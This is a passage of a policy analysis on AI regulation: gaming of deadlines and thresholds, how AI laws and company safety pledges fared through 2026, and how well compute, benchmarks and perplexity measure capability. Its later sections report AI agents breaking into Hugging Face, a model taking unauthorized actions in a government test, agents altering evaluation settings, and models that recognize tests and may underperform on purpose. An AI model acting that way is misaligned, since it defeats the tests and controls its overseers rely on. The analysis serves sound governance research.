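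In July 2018, the European Commission accused EU carmakers of inflating their emissions results under the new test, which they denied (Müller, 2018, *EU carmakers 'inflating' emissions to skew carbon targets*). Transport & Environment, a campaign group that opposes the practice, calculated the effect in *Documents reveal*. A carmaker could manipulate the test so that a car emitting 100 grams per kilometer measured 105, then declare about 110. A 15% cut from 110 is 93.5, so the company would have to reduce the car's real emissions by only 6.5%.

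Transport & Environment's *Ending the CO2 cheating* (2018) argued that carmakers must have colluded, because higher official emissions mean higher taxes for a company's customers. This argument is plausible but doesn't prove collusion, since each company might have decided separately that easier targets were worth the higher taxes. The EU later closed much of the loophole by calculating the starting point for its targets from measured emissions instead of declared ones.

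Westover's suggested cap on AI research computing has a similar weakness, because it depends on a company's computing budget at the end of 2026. A company that knew about the cap early enough could raise its allowance for every later year by signing extra chip contracts before the end of 2026. A cap set at a fixed amount of computing would avoid this but would be harder to set fairly for companies of different sizes.

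### How much of this carries over to AI

Developers have different incentives to game a standard depending on whether it tightens on fixed dates or in response to measured results. If the law already sets the requirements for 2028 and 2030, a developer gains nothing by hiding a better safeguard, but it may gain by acting before each date. If the next requirement depends on results, a developer has no date to beat, but it will face a stricter requirement if it shows good results.

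AI developers might rush to train or release models before a deadline, but this is only conjecture. They would have a reason to if the law exempted older models, as diesel standards exempt trucks already on the road. But a truck bought in 2006 could still be working in 2020, whereas a better model may replace a new one within months. Most developers also run their models on computers they control, so a law could require them to add a safeguard to every model still in use, which would remove most of the advantage of an early release. This wouldn't work for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

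A rush to beat a deadline could still be more dangerous for AI than for trucks. A developer might cut its safety tests short, and it could use the exempt model to help build the next one. A truck built early pollutes, but it doesn't speed up the design of later trucks. Small, frequent steps should reduce the temptation to rush here too, if legislators can define them.

The ratchet effect probably matters more for safeguards than for capabilities. Developers want to show customers and investors that their models are capable, so a developer that hides a high score to stay below a capability threshold gives up sales. This deterrent is weak for models that developers use only internally, and companies could still try to influence the tests. Hiding a safeguard loses fewer sales, because few customers can tell how well a developer monitors for misuse. ARI's proposal to tighten requirements when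 a developer demonstrates stronger safety measures therefore gives developers more reason to hide their progress than a threshold based on the capabilities of models on sale.

Competition among developers should help, since several companies are working on similar safeguards. A developer with a clear lead might publicize its methods, hoping regulators will impose them on everyone. Karpf's complaint that Anthropic wants its rivals to adopt practices it already has fits this pattern. In Puller's model, this motive is useful. But safety researchers often publish their methods and move between companies, so a lead may not last long enough to justify the expense. The same openness makes improvements harder to hide.

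Compute thresholds are open to the kind of distortion Ito and Sallee found in Japan. A company is unlikely to turn away revenue just to stay below $500 million, but it may be able to train a model with slightly less than 10²⁶ FLOP and make up the difference with better algorithms. A regulator would have trouble proving this because only a few AI models come near such a threshold each year, whereas Ito and Sallee could detect clusters because carmakers sold many models.

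Developers can prepare a model for the official safety test alone, whether standards tighten on a schedule or at a capability threshold. In Europe, researchers could expose the gap between official and actual fuel use because drivers had to buy the extra fuel and their purchases were recorded. An AI law would need its own independent record of what happens after release. Logs of attempted misuse and reports of accidents could provide part of it, if outsiders could check that they were complete. They would reveal little about a model that behaves well until it gets a rare opportunity to do serious harm.

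## Have AI laws and company commitments kept their dates and thresholds?

Since 2023, governments have set dates for AI rules, and companies have promised extra safeguards once their models reach certain abilities. Some of these dates and thresholds have now been reached. Europe and Colorado postponed their most demanding duties, while lighter duties mostly began on time. Companies added safeguards at several thresholds, but Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

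### Europe's choice between a trigger and a date

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, with duties starting in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, began in February 2025. Duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, followed in August 2025. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, had until 2 August 2026 to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Makers of regulated products that contain high-risk AI, such as medical devices, had another year. This schedule phased in the requirements without making them stricter once they began.

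Companies wanted technical standards they could follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, but the European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay. A spokesman for the European Commission replied that there would be no pause, but the Commission proposed one in November.

In that proposal, part of a package called the digital omnibus, the European Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk duties to whether standards or other guidance were available. Once the Commission decided that these were adequate, companies would have had six months to comply, or twelve for AI in products. Without such a decision, the duties would have begun on backstop dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

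The EU's governments and Parliament preferred fixed dates. The governments took this position on 13 March 2026, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI qualifications. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, dropped the trigger and kept the two backstop dates. The duties will start 16 months late for most high-risk systems and 12 months late for AI in products.

The trigger could only have made the duties apply earlier than those dates. If the Commission had found the standards adequate in March 2027, most companies would have had to comply in September instead of December. Lawmakers gave up the chance of earlier compliance so that companies had a date to plan for. They also removed a reason to delay the standards. Company employees help write European standards, and under the trigger, each month of delay before June 2027 would have postponed their employers' duties by a month.

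According to the regulation, the delay was needed because standards were late and governments were slow to set up national authorities, which would have made compliance needlessly expensive. Carmakers got extra time in 1973 because their catalysts weren't ready, whereas the European delay was mainly due to unprepared public authorities and standards bodies. We can therefore learn little from it about whether a deadline can produce missing technology.

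The late change to the deadline shows how hard it is to trust an announced date. The law firm Garrigues notes that the regulation moving the deadline was published only on 24 July 2026. It took effect three days later, six days before the old deadline. A company that had believed the Commission's assurance a year earlier had already paid to comply, an expense it could have postponed by ignoring the assurance.

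The delay also lets more systems avoid the rules. If a company lawfully sells a single unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling that type without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Companies now have at least another year to make that first sale, much as trucking companies bought trucks ahead of schedule in 2006.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule, although the code of practice explaining them came out about ten weeks late, in July 2025. These duties affect far fewer companies, and the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. The omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. That was less than five months after the omnibus was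 adopted, so lawmakers can set a short deadline when they agree about a narrow harm.

### What the American states have scheduled

California's SB 53 took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and send California summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check their claims.

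How strict SB 53 is depends partly on each company. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the developer can weaken that framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers also have some reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking any commitment they add.

Nothing in SB 53 gets stricter automatically. From 2027, California's technology department must advise each year on whether to update the definitions, including the thresholds, but only the legislature can change them. In the EU, the Commission itself can change the compute threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models.

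The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before the law's start date, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban, the bill's most demanding part. The changes also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and brought the law close to SB 53. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

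Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and from 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Of the three state laws, it comes closest to scheduled tightening, because developers will have to provide stronger evidence in 2028 than in 2027. But it only adds the audit duty a year after the others and does not schedule increasingly demanding audits.

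Colorado's 2024 law covers discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, not frontier models. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators who couldn't agree on how to amend it moved the date to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Pillsbury also mentions a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws, so the Illinois audits may never begin either.

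### A secret threshold in Washington

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, creates a capability threshold but attaches no mandatory duties to it. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials had 60 days to design classified tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides how well a model must perform to count as a "covered frontier model."

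Developers of such a model can choose to give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorize compulsory licensing. Trump had called off signing a broader version in May, reportedly after several technology executives objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

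Officials came close to meeting the 60-day deadline. They briefed some companies on the framework in the first week of August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would see their models. Because the threshold is classified, the public can't check whether officials apply it consistently or change it.

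### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASL) and matched each level with safeguards. A model at ASL-3 could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, so it needed stronger filters and better protection against theft. If models improved faster than Anthropic could add the required safeguards, the company would pause training.

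In October 2024, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy around capability thresholds and extended the maximum time between rounds of tests from three months to six. It also disclosed that it had finished one round three days after the old deadline. The new version kept the possibility of a pause but allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

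Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into use on 22 May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. It added filters to block such help and tightened the model's security. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Anthropic kept its promise to add safeguards, but only after making the security standard easier to meet.

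In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Axios quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe." Anthropic also said that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company couldn't achieve the strongest security levels alone. It said it would instead publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and would still consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

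These are serious reasons, but it was already obvious in 2023 that rivals might not stop. Anthropic's change of mind looks a lot like time inconsistency, because the promise was easy to make while the dangerous models were years away and became harder to keep as they approached. The difficulty of measuring the thresholds was a better reason to change, since the company had learned about it by running the tests. SB 53 was already in force, but it wouldn't have prevented the change because it allows developers to revise their frameworks.

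### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The new version kept two levels, High and Critical, and stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, much like Anthropic's safety valve.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, and as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, with GPT-5.3-Codex. Like Anthropic, it did so as a precaution, without proof that either model had reached the High threshold. Both times it added the safeguards its framework required and released the model.

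OpenAI faced a harder test at the Critical level, where its 2025 framework required it to halt further development of a model until it had specified suitable safeguards. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. It said it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. As far as Axios could tell, no leading company had previously committed to slowing work on one of its models because of the model's cyber abilities.

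Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the stricter security requirements the company had defined, such as isolating AI-written code from the internet. Some training and testing of Astra met these requirements and continued, but much of the other work remained paused. OpenAI monitored Astra whenever the model used tools, and staff had to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert was false. The company estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models being watched.

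The threshold therefore changed what OpenAI did, and the change had some downsides for the company. But OpenAI had to work out many of the safeguards when the model was already close to the threshold, and it decided itself when they were good enough. It also announced that it would revise the framework. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by 11 September (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), at most five weeks after the warning.

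Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025, and issued an updated version that February. The framework uses "critical capability levels", with alert thresholds set below them. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, and Google DeepMind said it would test more often and speed up work on safeguards. The company, too, has left itself room to take account of what other developers do.

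An early alert like this addresses part of OpenAI's problem with Astra by starting work on safeguards sooner, but it doesn't address competition. All three companies' policies take rivals' behavior into account, so a single reckless developer could give the others a reason to lower their safeguards.

### The pauses of 2026

The companies also slowed down several times in 2026 without reaching any threshold they had announced. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, citing both the break-in and the warning about Astra. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.

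Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government cybersecurity test. Anthropic had already begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April.

More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Some people in the industry credited the letter with bringing about the pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down."

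OpenAI paused training in September after a configuration error gave one of its research models limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to need further pauses, according to Yonhap's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). Outsiders had no test for whether that confidence was justified. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Reuters reported the restart about three weeks later.

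Anthropic's delay in November was different because no incident had prompted it (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company moved the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei explains that Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well it behaves as people intend (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic could therefore lose much of its lead, even though Lifland expects the delay to hold back dangerous capabilities by only days.

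Nine months earlier, Anthropic had argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic can delay briefly and stay near the front of AI development. The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so investors don't seem to have worried about the delay. But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, so one day's rise is weak evidence.

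*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) also reports Anthropic's 14-day wait. This rule is more specific than a promise to pause until safeguards are good enough, and it is easier to check if outsiders can see when the wait begins and how Anthropic uses the model. They may be able to, because Amodei promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and they had started by the end of November.

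### Promises and outcomes

The table covers the main promises and what had become of them by early December 2026.

| Promise | Date or trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans and general-purpose model duties | February and August 2025 | Both began on time |
| EU duties for most high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Began on time |
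| Colorado's AI law | 1 February 2026 | Moved to 30 June 2026, then challenged in court |
| New York and Illinois laws | January 2027; Illinois audits from 2028 | Not yet due |
| Early government access under Order 14409 | Classified cyber threshold | Voluntary; officials briefed companies in August 2026 |
| Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards | Model may help make biological weapons | Added in May 2025, after one standard was narrowed |
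| Anthropic: pause training | Safeguards fall behind capability | Promise withdrawn in February 2026 |
| OpenAI: safeguards for High models | Biology or cyber ability | Added in July 2025 and February 2026 |
| OpenAI: safeguards for Critical models | Cyber ability | Development slowed in August 2026; launch by 11 September |
| Google DeepMind: response to early alert | Cyber ability | More testing and faster work on safeguards in 2025 |
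| Anthropic: 14-day wait | New frontier model finished | Announced in November 2026; too new to judge |

Five of the legal start dates in the table had arrived by August 2026, counting the two European ones from 2025 separately, and governments kept three of them. These are the best-known AI laws rather than a random sample, and even in a random sample, three out of five would be consistent with governments keeping anywhere from about 15% to 95% of such dates. The companies' promises are even harder to count as separate cases, because OpenAI and Anthropic watch each other closely and reacted to some of the same events in 2026.

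There are too few cases to do more than suggest an explanation. The duties that began on time were mostly bans on rare practices or requirements to publish and report, which cost large companies little. The EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's law cover ordinary businesses in many industries, so more companies had a reason to ask for a delay. Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI added filters and security measures that let them keep releasing models, but Anthropic dropped the promise that could have stopped it from training models.

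The laws also provide almost no evidence about scheduled tightening. The EU and Colorado postponed the start of requirements that were never set to become stricter, and the Illinois audits are still more than a year away. There is more evidence about company thresholds, but it comes mostly from cases in which the same company set the threshold, ran the tests and decided what to do about the result. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an AI developer reaches a threshold that a regulator can enforce.

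## Can AI capability be measured well enough to trigger a rule?

A regulator that enforces a capability threshold will eventually have to defend a measurement in court. Two laboratories testing the same model should get nearly the same result, and a developer shouldn't be able to easily change that result without reducing the model's abilities. A higher result should indicate greater danger, and the regulator needs it before that danger arises.

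Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that every policy in its original 2024 review contained capability thresholds. Lehane announced in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI wants Congress to make capability-based safety rules mandatory.

Some existing thresholds are too loosely worded to test. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a forum essay, criticizes an OpenAI threshold that depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. The speedup must last "several months", but OpenAI doesn't say how many months that is or what counts as one generation of improvement. Even with better definitions, a regulator would only learn about the speedup months after it began.

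### Counting operations and dollars

Of the possible triggers, training compute is the easiest to measure. As Heim and Koessler explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company supplying the chips can check it without learning the developer's secrets. Cutting compute to stay under a threshold usually makes the model weaker, so the rule is hard to evade.

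But a fixed number of operations produces more capability every year as training methods improve, and nobody knows exactly how fast. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations* cites an Epoch AI estimate implying that the compute needed for a given ability halves every 4.5 to 14.3 months. If a hacking ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, in three years it would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ at the slow end of that range and 4 × 10²³ at the fast end. A compute threshold that falls by formula could easily fall too slowly or too quickly.

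That estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that improvements made after pretraining could add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, and that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) objects that nearly every major AI rule was based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs would remain the main source of progress.

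As a result, the thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ no longer work well. According to Hyperdimensional's *An Extraordinary Alien*, OpenAI's first reasoning models advanced the frontier in September 2024 but probably stayed below both thresholds.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute would cover GPT-4 but probably miss a newer, smaller model that scores higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and most estimates put its training slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, from April 2026, scores 145 but activates only about 3 billion of its parameters (the numbers a model learns) for each token, or small piece of text. Pretraining takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so reaching 10²⁵ would take more than 500 trillion tokens, many times what developers have reported using.

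Some small models need little compute to train because they learn from the output of a large one. A developer can then report only the small model's compute, which Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) call the distillation loophole in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They would count the compute for both models, but exempt work done only to reduce risks so that developers aren't penalized for it. They also want separate thresholds for money and compute. If there were only a compute threshold, a developer could stay under it by paying people to write data, which needs no compute, instead of generating the data by machine, which is cheaper but needs a lot. If there were only a spending threshold, the developer could do the reverse.

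Dollar thresholds also become outdated. A model that costs $100 million to train today will cost less as chips and methods improve, so a fixed cost threshold will miss increasingly capable models each year. Revenue thresholds have a similar problem. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. At that rate, a company with steady revenue of $400 million a year could sell 13 times as much AI of the same quality in the second year and remain below a $500 million threshold.

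*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models. Under this approach, a regulator doesn't have to decide which operations belong to which model. This is a sensible way to choose whom a law covers, but a company's size gives little indication of when its duties should become stricter.

### Capability scores that disagree

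Benchmarks measure ability more directly than compute does, but they often disagree. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). But when Epoch AI gave both models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

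An earlier round of the same exercise helps explain how this can happen. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too small a token budget (the amount of text they could produce). As a result, 22% of the runs gave no answer, and GPT-6 Astra presented this as a finding about the models. Most benchmarks give models little chance to make that kind of mistake because their tasks tend to have easily graded answers.

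Hand grading has its own weaknesses. The October round had only 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so two or three tasks could produce a 17-point gap. In another test of practical work, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked the other model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first across 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and law, although it did badly at software engineering.

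Models with similar scores on the index can also differ widely in how much practical work they complete. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.5, though their ECI scores are only about four points apart. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3%, despite scoring a point lower on the index than GPT-5.5.

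A legislature therefore has to decide which ability it is worried about. Lee split the ECI by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall but 164 on software, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 on software. Of the two, a threshold of 165 would catch only GPT-6 Astra on the overall index and only Fable 5.1 on the software index. If the law is about hacking, the software score is probably the better guide.

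The index also has ordinary measurement error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159 to 166, or about three points either way. At 14 points a year, that is nearly three months of progress. The interval is much wider for some models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, where it runs from 141 to 158.

A model's score can change when Epoch AI updates the index, even if the model stays the same. Fable 5.1 had 164 points in Lee's comparison but 166 in Mantell and Stewart's October newsletter. Under a threshold of 165, the update would have given Fable 5.1's developer new duties. A law could avoid this by using a fixed version of the index, but that version would leave out newer and harder tests.

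Developers can also influence scores by choosing what text to train on. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) reports that scores closely follow how well the words in a model's training data match those in the benchmark. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold might remove text resembling the test, though doing so would risk making the model worse at useful work.

### One model, two scores

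A benchmark score can depend as much on how testers run the benchmark as on the model. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal. A program called a harness passes the game to the model and determines what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, as Constantin reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). ARC Prize also revised five of its published figures after the launch.

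GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a special setup in November, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Suppose a law required outside audits for any developer whose model scored 80%. OpenAI would have needed audits from early September 2026 if the law allowed adapted setups, but would still have been exempt in early December if it required the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), so Anthropic would also have been exempt, by one point.

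With a result that close, the number of test runs matters too. If repeated runs typically varied by two percentage points, a model with a true average of 79% would score 80% or more about 31% of the time. The chance that at least one of three runs reached 80% would be about 67%, so the law would need to specify how many runs to average. Averaging several runs is affordable, since one run of GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness cost $26,000.

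Deciding which setup should count is harder. The adapted setup better reflects what users could achieve, but the developer usually knows best which settings help. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when space ran short. OpenAI wanted a high score, so it had good reason to publish this. A developer would have a reason to keep quiet if a score of 80% triggered an expensive duty, so the law would have to make it disclose the best setup it knows.

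### Tests that wear out

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve all its games and the best models scored under 1%. A legislature that chose an 80% threshold that month might have expected years of warning, but a model had scored 100% eight months later. The test could no longer distinguish that model from a stronger one.

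Other tests stop being useful because their questions leak or their answers are wrong. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix faults in real software. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported verdicts on four more benchmarks. Epoch AI had judged three of them flawed.

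A single benchmark is therefore a poor basis for a law that may take four to six years to pass and enforce. A composite index lasts longer because its maintainers can add harder tests. But the regulator would then have to depend on a private group that can change the formula, or hire people to maintain its own index.

### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a common measure for all developers and published OpenAI's own results. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the three pieces of text that actually come next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverses, 2, 4 and 8, which is the cube root of 64, or 4. A better model that gave each piece a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

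*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative abilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's test reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2. Before going beyond a limit, developers might have to find a better way to monitor models' reasoning.

Perplexity has advantages as a trigger. It reflects better training methods as well as extra compute. A developer can measure it during training and as soon as pretraining ends, before anyone turns the model into a product.

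Perplexities of different companies' models can't be compared directly, because models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose one model treats a word as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/8, while another splits the word into three pieces and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 8 and the second a perplexity of 2. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more pieces per word than OpenAI's, so a limit on unadjusted perplexity would apply to Anthropic sooner. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting the figures wouldn't be hard, and Taylor and McCoy propose one way to correct for such differences in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*.

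The more serious problem is that perplexity leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's perplexity figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A change in how OpenAI's models divide text may partly explain this. Even so, the ECI rose by 27 points between the two models, almost two years' progress at the recent rate, and a perplexity threshold might have missed nearly all of that rise.

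Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated this gap using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equally good base perplexity, and by 13.3 points a year among the best downloadable models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would slow progress that much, especially if companies responded by putting more effort into later training.

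Developers could also deliberately make perplexity look worse. Ivanov notes that a model which never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, though perhaps not a subtler one. Davidmanheim still thinks perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that if a certain kind of model predicts some text accurately and confidently, there must be other text on which it has low perplexity but is wrong. Perplexity can therefore mislead someone choosing between models, but the proof doesn't show how often that happens across a large and varied sample of text.

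The connection to danger is also weak. Pachocki says he doesn't know what new abilities will appear at 0.68 to 0.7, and that developers may not be testing for them. A regulator could measure quite accurately how close AI is to that limit without knowing whether the limit is too high or too low.

### Models that recognize or influence a test

A test gives a false reading if the model recognizes it and behaves differently as a result. The model might do worse on purpose at a dangerous task, or behave more safely than it would in ordinary use. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognizing tests as they become more capable, and expects the main ways of auditing their alignment to become less reliable.

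Models have also interfered with their tests. METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face break-in, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. In a separate incident in July, agents changed evaluation settings on OpenAI's own computers, according to an OpenAI account quoted in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both incidents show that a regulator can't assume a test is safe from interference by the model, though neither shows that a model hid an ability in order to stay below a legal threshold.

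Compute counts largely avoid this problem, because a supplier's records don't depend on how the model behaves. Perplexity is also less vulnerable, since testers can measure it before later training teaches the model to pursue goals. Tests of a finished agent's abilities are the most vulnerable, but they are the closest to the harms a law is meant to prevent.

### Models outsiders haven't seen

Public scores mostly cover models that customers can already use, but OpenAI's perplexity data included an unreleased model well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, a public index is three months out of date, and the company could use that time to build the next model.

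Developers control most access to such models, and even Executive Order 14409 relies on their consent. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's June proposal for federal law left the institutions that would assess models largely unspecified, so the government would have to build much of the capacity for assessment.

Evaluators working inside a company, as Amodei proposes, could test a model before its first internal use. They could also see unpublished test results, ask engineers which settings work best, and check the company's reports against its compute records. None of this would help much if they needed permission for each test or couldn't tell the regulator what they found.

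### A noisy score against a guessed date

No measure does well on all four requirements.

| Measure | Repeatable? | Hard to game? | Linked to danger? | Available in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, with agreed accounting | Mostly; distillation is a loophole | Weakly, and less each year | Before training |
| Revenue or spending | Yes | Partly | Very weakly | Budgets early, revenue late |
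| One benchmark | Only with a fixed setup | No | Depends on the test | After training; may wear out within months |
| ECI | Within about three points for leading models | Partly | Moderately | Usually after release |
| Hand-graded work | Depends on the graders | Mostly | Fairly well for similar work | Soon after testers get access |
| Perplexity | Yes, with the same text and adjusted units | Disputed | Weakly; omits later training | During or after pretraining |

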